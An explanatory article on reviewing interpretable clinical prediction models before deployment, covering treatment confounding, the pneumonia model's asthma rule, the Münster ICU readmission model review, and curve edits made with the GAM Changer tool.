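# Model interpretability and expert review of algorithmic decision rules before deployment

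## What it means to review a model's rules before it is used

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a person into an estimate of what will happen to that person, such as whether a patient will survive an infection or an applicant will repay a loan. One common way to get such a formula is machine learning, in which a program takes in thousands of past records, each with some inputs (age, blood pressure, test results) and the outcome that followed. The program adjusts the numbers in the formula until its estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Any relation between inputs and prediction learned this way is a decision rule, whether it is an if-then statement, a weight or a curve. In expert review, people who know the subject inspect the model before anyone uses it and decide what to keep, change or reject.

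Experts have reason to review a model's rules before it is used, because the model is not fitted to find causes. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that most such models are fitted only to minimize error, and correlation alone can be enough for that. So a decision rule can describe the records correctly and still hurt people once someone acts on it.

### How a true rule can do harm

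In medicine, misleading rules often come from treatment. Suppose an illness kills 20 in 100 patients under ordinary care and 5 in 100 under intensive care, and the hospital always gives these patients intensive care. Patients without the illness stay on ordinary wards, where 10 in 100 die. A model fitted to the hospital's records will treat the illness as protective, because patients who have it die half as often. That rule is accurate for the records, but if the hospital uses the model to choose whom to send home, it takes away the care that kept the death rate low. This is treatment confounding, in which a group looks low-risk in the data because doctors treated it more intensively. The best-known case is a learned rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

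Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that when a model ignores treatment, it estimates risk "under current care", so a low estimate may only mean that similar patients got good care. For example, British doctors use QRISK3, which estimates ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should start statins. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the follow-up years, so the model can rate a person as low-risk because similar people later took statins.

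Adding treatment to the inputs doesn't fix this by itself. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the entry for the drugs lowers the figure to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think it more likely that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, led both to the prescription and to the higher risk. The lower figure is therefore no reason to tell her to stop taking the drugs.

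Ordinary accuracy checks tend to miss all of this. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. If a model predicting death has an AUC of 0.85, it gives the higher risk to the patient who died in 85% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The test patients normally come from the same hospitals as the training patients, with the same treatment habits, so a treatment-confounded rule improves the score. Obvious cases can also inflate it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a fertility-clinic model whose reported figure was too high because the sample contained many of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes that developers should put a model's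 effects on treatment policy and patient outcomes ahead of its predictive performance.

### From rule lists to language models

Reading a model's rules before it is used might catch a harmful rule that testing can miss, if the rules are readable. An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. There are many degrees of interpretability between the two.

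Rule lists are among the easiest models to review. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces one for stroke risk. If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the risk is 58.9%; otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, it is 47.8%; otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischemic attack, it is 23.8%; and so on, down to 8.7% for patients who meet none of the conditions. The first condition a patient meets determines the risk. A reader can still mistake 47.8% for the risk of everyone with a cerebrovascular disorder, when it applies only to those who don't meet the first condition.

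Scoring systems replace the conditions with points. Rudin and colleagues give an example for sleep apnea in which a patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are referred for testing. A 62-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 2 and is referred, but at 58 she would have scored minus 2 and would not have been.

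Logistic regression does the same sum with decimal weights and then converts the total to a probability. The weights are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, or about −2.2 in log-odds, and adding 1 raises the risk to 23%. A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 raises the risk to 73%. A weight of 1 therefore adds 13 percentage points for one patient and 23 for another, so a reviewer who reads weights as percentages will misjudge their effects. *IDEA* (2026), a framework that attaches a logistic model to a language model, addresses this by letting experts work with the change in probability when a factor goes from absent to present, averaged over every combination of the other factors.

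Logistic regression also has a built-in stiffness: each extra year of age adds the same amount, from 20 to 90. A generalized additive model (GAM) drops that restriction and gives each input its own curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of death. The link function g turns that probability into log-odds. The constant b₀ is the baseline, x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, and each f is a risk function, the curve or table that shows how much one input raises or lowers the total. Logistic regression is the special case where every f is a straight line. A GA2M adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for some pairs of inputs, and a reviewer can inspect each of these terms as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the common modern version of the GA2M. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana,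 Lou and colleagues (2015) center each term so that it averages zero over the training patients, which lets a reviewer delete a term without biasing the predictions as a whole.

Nobody can hold fifty curves in mind and compute a prediction, but a reviewer can still read such a model one curve at a time. Lipton distinguishes models that a person can work through whole from models whose parts make sense individually. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to current methods. They put decision trees, which are branching series of questions, in the first group, and logistic regression and EBMs in the second. Reading by parts helps expert review considerably, because a reviewer can spot a bad curve for a single input by looking at that curve alone. However, the parts depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination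 can carry a positive or a negative weight for flu risk, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Reviewers cannot understand a boosted-tree model by reading it one part at a time, because its trees mix inputs. The model adds up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Any one tree is easy to read, but the effect of an input such as age is spread across many of them. EBMs are also built by boosting, but each of their trees uses only one input or one pair of inputs, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve.

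A neural network mixes its inputs far more thoroughly, passing them through layer after layer of weighted sums, and a single weight in the middle has no meaning that a doctor could check. Language models are very large neural networks trained on text. Researchers study the insides of these models, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, concede that the methods require specialized software and a deep understanding of model internals, and that most need direct access to the weights. A hospital committee usually has no such software, expertise or access.

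This ordering is rough, because a model's size matters about as much as its type. Lipton argues that a long enough rule list, a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a very large additive model, and they suggest sorting the terms by importance.

### Secrecy and complexity

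Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses COMPAS to distinguish models that are black boxes because they are secret from those that are too complex for people to understand. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula private, but its documentation suggests that the formula would be simple enough to interpret if it were published. The obstacle is a trade secret, which a contract or statute could remove. Disclosure does much less for a large neural network, because an expert such as a cardiologist could see every weight and still not understand how the model makes its predictions.

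*How the machine thinks* also identifies technical illiteracy as a source of opacity. A statistician can read a risk function written in log-odds, but the nurse who has to judge it may not be able to. Better displays and some teaching help with this, but not with the other two problems.

### Rules, explanations and outputs

An expert reviewing a model may be able to read its rules directly. A black box has no readable rules, so the expert is usually given a post hoc explanation instead, which is an account of the model's output that a second method produces after training. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, splits one prediction into contributions from the inputs. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which average risk is 10%, one patient's risk is 15%, and SHAP attributes +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1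 to current medications. This resembles the readout of an additive model, but an additive model computes its answer by summing those contributions, whereas SHAP works them out afterwards for a model that computed its answer some other way. How faithful such explanations are is disputed. Other post hoc methods describe the whole model, for instance by plotting how predicted risk changes on average as one input varies. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that all these methods show associations the model learned, and that an input with a large contribution need not be a cause.

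The remaining option is to look at outputs on test cases. Reviewers can do this with any model, even a secret one. They run it on patients whose outcomes are known, or on invented patients who differ in one respect, and see whether the answers make sense. But somebody has to think of the right case, while a reader going through a list of rules can find a fault that nobody suspected. In practice, a review can combine these approaches. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a review page with the learned factors, a language model's annotations of each patient's notes, the patients the model got wrong, and its performance on records held back from training.

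Reviewers check a model's rules once, or at intervals, before the model is used on patients. A clinician checking predictions at the bedside sees one patient and one number, has little time, and may know things that the database lacks. That knowledge can save an individual, but it is poorly suited to finding a bad rule, because a risk estimate that is somewhat too low for every patient in a group can look plausible each time. Correcting the model also changes every decision it informs, not just one patient's. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretability is probably unnecessary where a human can verify the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A doctor can see that an outline is wrong, but cannot check a predicted 4% risk of death by looking at it.

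### The steps of a review

Reading a rule protects people only if someone acts on what they find. Orgad and colleagues similarly want research on neural networks to be judged by the decisions it leads people to make. In expert review before deployment, getting from reading a rule to fixing a problem takes five steps, and a review can fail at any of them.

1. See the rule. The expert needs it on a screen or a page. Secrecy prevents this outright, and a model with thousands of terms prevents it in practice.
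2. Understand it. During the covid-19 pandemic a British model contained a visible, correctly computed coefficient that linked current smoking to a lower risk of death. Its makers warned against a causal reading. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking protects, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies. A likely explanation is that the model also included lung disease and other consequences of smoking, which absorbed part of the harm.
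3. Judge it wrong. Here "wrong" means wrong for the intended use, since the rule may be perfectly right about the data. Experts can err in both directions, by passing a bad rule that sounds plausible or by striking out a surprising one that is true.
4. Change it. Model editing means changing a trained model's rules directly, without retraining. Additive models suit this because each risk function stands apart from the others; Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present a tool, GAM Changer, in which a doctor can drag or flatten a stretch of curve. With a neural network the expert usually has to ask for different data or different inputs and a new round of training, and then start again at the first step.
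5. Know what the change did. GAM Changer recalculates performance after every edit, for all patients or for a chosen subgroup, and keeps a history so that users can undo a mistake. It also shows who else the edit touches: a change to the curve for old age falls more heavily on women, because they live longer.

The last step is difficult when the fault is treatment confounding. The patients used to measure the edit went through the same hospitals and got the same treatment, so the bad rule also holds for them. Correcting it should therefore leave the AUC level or lower it, and the expert will have to argue on other grounds that the edited model is safer.

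## The pneumonia models and the asthma rule

The asthma rule came out of a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh that aimed to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, and doctors would send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and hospitalize high-risk ones. The team tried many kinds of model but rejected the most accurate kind. Caruana and colleagues explained why in 2015.

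### The records and the rule

The main set of records covers 14,199 adults who were inpatients with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

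Every patient in the records had been in hospital, but the team wanted to know who could stay out. Cooper and colleagues therefore assumed that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this directly would have meant sending patients home at random, which they ruled out as unethical. The assumption probably fails for people with asthma.

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that produces if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule it produced, which predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the program learned the rule that a history of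 asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The rule looked odd even without medical training, and the people training the models asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they treat these patients aggressively. According to the 2015 paper, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana was more cautious in 2017, writing that they "probably" went straight into hospital and "possibly" into intensive care. He added that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account reports how many went to intensive care, so the explanation is an informed guess.

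People with asthma would still seek help early whatever model the hospital used, so the part of their advantage that comes from early arrival is real. The part that comes from aggressive treatment disappears if the model sends them home. Selection may also have played a role. If doctors admitted people with asthma for pneumonia too mild to hospitalize anyone else, the asthmatic patients in the records were less ill to begin with.

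### Why the team rejected the networks

The project's most accurate models were neural networks trained to predict death together with related outcomes, such as length of stay. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The larger gap comes from a different set of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) analyse in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for a failure of breathing or circulation. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but only 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of the way it selected its inputs. The rule learner, with 35 rules, scored 0.851 against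 the network's 0.863, and that difference was not statistically significant. A team that insisted on a readable model would therefore have given up much less than the difference between 0.86 and 0.77.

The team considered putting a network into a clinical trial but decided against it. The asthma fault was fixable, and Caruana and colleagues list some possible repairs: retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma input, or relabeling every asthmatic patient as having died. The last is crude, since it treats intensive care as if it were death. The team worried that a network more accurate than the rules might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

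So the team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but fixing that meant changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

Because the rule learner had learned the asthma rule, Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had too, but nobody showed this. They wrote that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", while in his slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana wrote "probably". Some retellings leave out the doubt. For example, *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualizing black-box models, states as fact that the network would have moved asthmatics down the triage order.

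It is still reasonable to infer that the neural network learned the asthma pattern. Logistic regression captured it with a single weight, so a flexible network could easily have learned it too, and doing so would have improved its accuracy. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes a similar case in the same pneumonia data, where an odd age pattern in an additive model also appears in two black-box models. The team could have checked directly by running the same patient's record through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, but Caruana and colleagues report no such test. It would have settled the question about asthma, but not the larger worry about faults that nobody suspected.

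### The 2015 reanalysis

Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to data from the same 14,199 inpatients, keeping the 46 inputs and the original split between training and test patients. Their model has 56 terms, one for each input and 10 for pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with simpler models and with two black-box methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many decision trees.

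| Model | Readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 |
| GAM | Yes, curve by curve | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | Yes, curve by curve | 0.8576 |

The AUCs range from logistic regression's to the GA2M's, which is 0.014 higher, so the GA2M ranks about 14 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, though Caruana says the GA2M is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

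The asthma term was again negative, so it lowered the predicted risk of death. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got care earlier or more aggressively, and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed this. In later talks, Caruana added heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he said that adding up such terms leads to the absurd result that a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and an obstructed airway is rated low risk.

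Nobody in the 1990s had recognized the chest-pain or lung-disease patterns, even though the team had readable models. According to Caruana, this was because the rule learner never produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. This supports the team's fear that the data contained other misleading patterns. It is also a reason not to rely on a readable model to show what a black box has learned, because the readable model may have missed the pattern. Expert review protects patients best when the hospital uses the same model that the experts read.

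Some curves pointed to problems with the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database had coded both normal and missing readings as zero.

Predicted risk also jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the second reflects doctors treating patients over 85 differently, in a way that raises their risk of dying. If so, treatment would confound the predictions in the opposite direction from asthma, because weaker care would make these patients look more dangerous to treat at home than they are. But there are less data at that age, and Caruana and colleagues say the jump could also be an artifact of the model.

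### The repair in numbers

An additive model makes the correction to the asthma rule easy to follow. In this example, the baseline is −2.197 in log-odds, a 10% risk, which is close to the death rate in the records. The other numbers are invented. A patient's age, test results and other findings add 0.5, and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −2.197 + 0.5 − 0.4 = −2.097, which converts to a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.097), or 10.9%. The hospital in the example admits anyone whose risk is 15% or more.

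| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (as learned) | −2.097 | 10.9% | Send home |
| 0 (deleted) | −1.697 | 15.5% | Admit |
| +0.4 (reversed) | −1.297 | 21.5% | Admit |

Here, deleting the term is enough to change the decision. With a threshold of 20%, this patient would be admitted only if the term were reversed.

A threshold of 15% is far higher than the project's doctors had in mind. The clinician on the 2005 study thought that, for dire outcomes, probabilities between 1% and 5% should influence where a patient is treated. A healthier patient, whose other findings subtract 1.0 instead of adding 0.5, has a risk of 2.7% with the asthma term as learned, 3.9% with it deleted and 5.7% with it reversed. A hospital that admits at 5% would therefore admit this patient if the term were reversed, but not if it were deleted. Whether the term is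 set to zero or to a positive number can matter as much as whether it is edited at all.

No method of fitting can determine the right number from the records, because they contain few or no asthmatic patients who went without the special care. Zero means that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors on the project didn't believe. When Wang and colleagues had a physician edit a model of the same data in 2022, they set the effect to zero and called that conservative. A positive value fits the medical view better, but its size has to come from clinical judgment or other studies.

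A positive value also raises the average predicted risk above the death rate in the records. An ordinary calibration check, which compares predicted with observed deaths, would count this difference as an error even if the positive value makes triage safer.

### How much the case can prove

Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients who survive. Its asthmatic customers will keep getting aggressive care, so a model that rates them as low-risk will predict costs better. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) makes the same point about the data. The deaths were presumably counted correctly, but the hospital wanted to predict mortality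 with everything else equal, including treatment, and the model predicted actual mortality.

The account of the asthma rule comes mainly from the recollections of people who took part in the project. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the inputs but don't print the rule. The 1997 paper does say that it is hard to inspect a trained network or build medical expertise into it, but the main advantage it gives for simple models is that doctors might use them on paper.

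The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, fits the story less well. It argues for a neural network as a triage aid and does not mention the asthma rule. It estimates that following the network would have cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and saved the United States about $1.5 billion a year. Doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 test patients whom the network would have sent home, and the paper assumes that these patients would have done just as well at home. The asthma rule is a reason to doubt that assumption. The paper calls its results preliminary and asks for more validation, but it is much more favorable to neural networks than the later account, which describes the models as "too risky" to use on patients.

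Caruana and colleagues don't report how patients fared under the logistic regression, and nobody used the network on patients for comparison. So the case doesn't show how many people the decision protected, or whether the network's extra accuracy would have helped more patients than its hidden faults harmed. It does show that a model can score well on held-out patients while containing a rule that would be dangerous in use, and that people who could read the rule noticed it. One such success is little evidence of how often reviewers catch these faults.

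### What other inputs still carry after an edit

Deleting the asthma term may not remove everything the model learned about asthma, because other inputs overlap with it. People with asthma often wheeze, for instance, and the model has an input for wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change the curves for some of the other inputs because of these correlations.

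Removing the asthma input and retraining is riskier than editing the asthma term. Suppose the original model subtracts 0.4 for asthma and nothing for wheezing. Without the asthma input, wheezing is one of the best remaining signs of asthma, so the retrained model might subtract 0.2 for it. Wheezing patients with asthma would then still get half of the false reduction, wheezing patients without asthma would now get it too, and reviewers would no longer have a curve labelled "asthma" in which to see the problem. This is why Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, tells developers to keep suspect inputs during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and edit the terms afterwards.

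Editing after training avoids that problem because the other curves don't change. But those curves may already contain part of the effect. If training had split the reduction into −0.3 for asthma and −0.1 for wheezing, deleting the asthma term would leave the −0.1 in place. A patient who also has chronic lung disease would keep the reduction for that condition too, unless the reviewers edited it separately. In a GA2M, part of an effect can also be in a pair term. Caruana's slides show that a strong single curve with a weak pair can give the same predictions as a weak curve with a strong pair, so a reviewer who deletes the asthma curve also has to check the pairs that include asthma.

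Another input counts how many of ten conditions a patient has. Asthma is one of them, so everyone with asthma has a count of at least 1. In the 2015 model, a count of zero lowers the predicted risk. Someone with asthma and no other listed disease loses that reduction but gets the negative asthma term. Suppose going from zero to one disease adds 0.1 and the asthma term subtracts 0.4. The net effect of asthma for this patient is then −0.3. Setting the asthma term to zero would leave an effect of +0.1, which isn't quite neutral.

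A reviewer can check whether any effect of the asthma rule remains in the edited model by running it on two invented patients who differ only in asthma and the features that come with it, including the disease count and perhaps wheezing. The total difference between their predictions matters more than the value of any single term.

Unexpected effects are easier to find in a short model. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presented the Pneumonia Severity Index, a point score derived from the same 14,199 inpatients. The online reference FPnotebook lists its points, which include one for each year of age, 30 for cancer, 20 for liver disease and 10 for heart failure. The index doesn't score asthma, chronic lung disease or wheezing, so none of these wrongly lowers the score of a patient with asthma, but none raises it either.

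Edits also last only until the next round of training. If a hospital refits the model on newer records and its doctors still treat asthma aggressively, the negative term will probably come back, and someone will have to remove it again.

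## Clinicians reviewing and editing whole models

The doctors on the pneumonia project judged one odd rule because someone noticed it and brought it to a meeting. At the University Hospital Münster in Germany, two doctors and a developer read every risk function in a model and recorded what was wrong with each. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes that review, including the parts that came close to guesswork.

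### The Münster readmission model

Intensive-care doctors must decide when a patient is well enough for an ordinary ward, and a patient who leaves too early may come back sicker. The Münster model estimates the chance that a patient will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Hegselmann and colleagues built it from 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) had that outcome.

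The model is an EBM, so a reviewer can read it one function at a time, but at first it had far too many functions. For each repeated measurement, such as heart rate, the developers used the median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over each of three periods before discharge, which made 15 inputs. With the other inputs, the total was 1,423. The review later took about three minutes per function, so reviewing 1,423 functions would have taken about 70 hours. The developers therefore had a program first pick the 80 most useful single-input functions and then add five functions for pairs of inputs.

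### Four hours with 85 functions

One of the doctors worked in the intensive-care units concerned, and the other was responsible for the department's data infrastructure. The third reviewer had developed the model. Before starting, they agreed on four problems to look for. For each function, they settled what the curve showed, decided which of the problems it had, and then judged whether those were bad enough to justify removing the function. The review took four hours.

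They found no problems in 52 functions, removed 18, and kept 15 despite problems.

| Problem | Functions with it | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes a health care disparity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artifact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Has no effect that reviewers can interpret | 17 | 10 | 7 |

Some functions had more than one problem, so the columns add up to more than the number of functions. Seven functions that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team removed a function only if the problem was clear and would matter for many patients, so a strange bend in a range that few patients reach was not enough reason to remove it.

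The most useful discovery concerned partial thromboplastin time (PTT), the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot. One of the five PTT functions lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team looked at histograms of the patients' values and recognized that the hospital had measured PTT differently since 2019. The dip in risk came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and wouldn't hold for future ones, so the team removed all five functions. Nobody had raised the problem before, and only people who knew the hospital's records could have seen it.

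The team also removed all five pair functions because it couldn't interpret them. These were the model's five most important functions, measured by how far each one moved the predictions on average. One combined age with the three-day variation in base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance. Another combined the number of constipation drugs with the white-cell count. The doctors could follow what these functions showed, but they don't normally think about patients in terms of such combinations and couldn't work out what they implied for care.

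### Accuracy before and after

Removing the model's most important functions didn't reduce its accuracy, although it normally would. The pairs had made the model worse on held-out patients.

| Version | Functions | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs only | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| With the five pairs, as reviewed | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After the review | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

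The precision-recall area is more informative than the AUC when the outcome is rare. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return or die, and the area averages it over cutoffs that catch from none to all of the patients who do. Guessing would score about 0.057 here. Neither score is high. To catch half of the patients who will return or die, the final model has to flag about nine patients for each one it catches.

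Hegselmann and colleagues write that the review improved performance on held-out data, which suggests to them that the model generalizes better. Performance did improve over the 85-function version, but the gain probably comes from dropping the pairs, which an automatic test could also have caught. A fairer comparison is with the 80 single-input functions, of which the team removed 13. The AUC did not change, and the precision-recall area fell by 0.011, well within the variation of about 0.02 between test splits. Reviewing the single-input functions therefore caused little or no loss of accuracy, and the developers probably wouldn't have found the PTT fault by watching these scores.

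### The finding of no disparities

The zero in the table means that three people reviewed 85 functions and thought none reproduced unequal care. This is weak evidence that the model is fair. Age was the only demographic input among those functions. The patient's sex was available, but the selection program didn't pick it. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that automatic selection may have dropped important confounders, which the reviewers could not have noticed.

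A disparity can also be in the outcome the model predicts. Suppose one group of patients is less likely to get an intensive-care bed when they deteriorate on the ward. They would have fewer readmissions, so the model would rate them as safer to discharge, even though each curve looked medically ordinary. Finding this disparity requires comparing predictions and errors between groups, but the accuracy figures from Münster are for all patients together.

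### The team's own doubts

The reviewers had trouble deciding which functions to remove, because most had at least a trace of one of the problems and many were borderline. Hegselmann and colleagues call their rule for removal vague and expect that different reviewers would often disagree.

The reviewers also noticed that they tended to explain curves without clear evidence. One curve raised the risk for patients whose hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, was between about 25% and 28.5%, and lowered it for patients just below that range, although doctors would expect the risk to keep rising as hematocrit falls. One possible explanation is that patients with the lowest values had received transfusions, but the curve would look the same if they had not. A reviewer who believes such an explanation may keep a bad rule.

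When a function was hard to interpret, the team tended to trust that the algorithm had found something real, and had more difficulty justifying its removal. A safety check should be more suspicious of these functions, since the reviewers understood them least. The age function, one of the most important left in the model, still has a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

The doctors easily grasped the general idea of an additive model, as expected from an earlier reading test with twelve doctors, but found it harder to judge what a curve meant for patients. Doctors rarely work with the spread or trend of a measurement, and they normally weigh many measurements together over a patient's whole history. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that, before training, clinicians choose inputs they understand. They also suggest deciding how the hospital will use the model, so that the rules for removal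 can be more specific.

### Editing part of a curve

The Münster team either kept a function or removed it. This is a blunt way to repair a model. For example, the team removed two of the four functions for body temperature, but the program had fitted all four together, so the remaining two may carry part of whatever was wrong. GAM Changer, the editor that Wang and colleagues built, allows finer repairs. The user selects a stretch of a curve and then chooses a tool:

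- Interpolation draws a straight line from one end of the stretch to the other.
- Alignment flattens the stretch to the value at its left end, its right end, or its average.
- The monotonicity tool makes the stretch only rise or only fall, with as little change as possible.
- Deletion sets the stretch to zero, so that it no longer affects the prediction.

The choice of tool can change the edited scores. Suppose four neighboring steps of a curve have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with equally many patients at each, and the doctor thinks risk should never fall. The monotonicity tool replaces the middle two scores with their average, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The tool weights this average by the number of patients at each step, so with 300 patients at the 0.5 step and 100 at the 0.3 step, it would be 0.45. Interpolation ignores the middle scores and gives 0.2, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.6.

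GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance after each edit, including the types of error, and the user can limit these figures to patients in the selected range. To show whom the edit affects, the program compares these patients with everyone else on every other input and lists the biggest differences first.

Like version-control software, the program saves a snapshot of the model at each edit, with a time, an identifier and a message in which the user can give a reason. The user has to confirm every edit before saving the final model. A hospital could also use this record to see which edits to repeat after retraining.

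### The sepsis model

Two physicians on the research team tried the editor on medical models. One model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so its curves reflect doctors' decisions as well as the illness. It used the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its inputs were seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865. A physician edited the model while discussing the changes with three researchers on a video call.

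The temperature curve peaked at 96°F (35.6°C). There is no physiological reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician interpolated across the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. Wang and colleagues suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether a fever drug worked, so that treatment for sepsis began too late for the model to count it. They flattened the dip because it could make these children look healthier than they were. Between 104 and 105.5°F, they used the monotonicity tool to remove several smaller dips, because the physician worried that a child might die because their temperature fell into one of them.

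For breathing rate, the physician chose the monotonicity tool over interpolation for medical reasons. The predicted risk fluctuated among children who were breathing 7 to 40 times a minute more than normal for their age, when it should only have risen. Interpolation would have fixed that, but it would also have erased a plateau between 8 and 28, which the monotonicity tool preserved. Many children in that range have bronchiolitis or asthma and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

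The blood-pressure edits depended more on value judgments. The predicted risk fell once systolic pressure was more than 15 points below normal for the child's age, although very low pressure should be a warning sign. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the editor were more than 20 points below normal, and those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk for all of these low readings anyway, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the team kept a jump in risk for readings more than 95 points above normal, which were probably errors too.

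With these edits, the physician was partly deciding how many false alarms the hospital should accept. Wang and colleagues say they might prefer fewer false alarms in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. They don't report how many extra children the edited sepsis model would flag, which matters for the physician's decision.

### The age edits to the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues also edited the pneumonia model from 2015. Besides setting the asthma effect to zero, they changed the age curve in two places. One was after age 100, where the predicted risk dropped to about that of people 30 years younger. The drop might have been noise, since the data contain few people of that age, or people who live that long might be unusually robust. The physician didn't want to deny them care on such weak evidence, so the team gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients.

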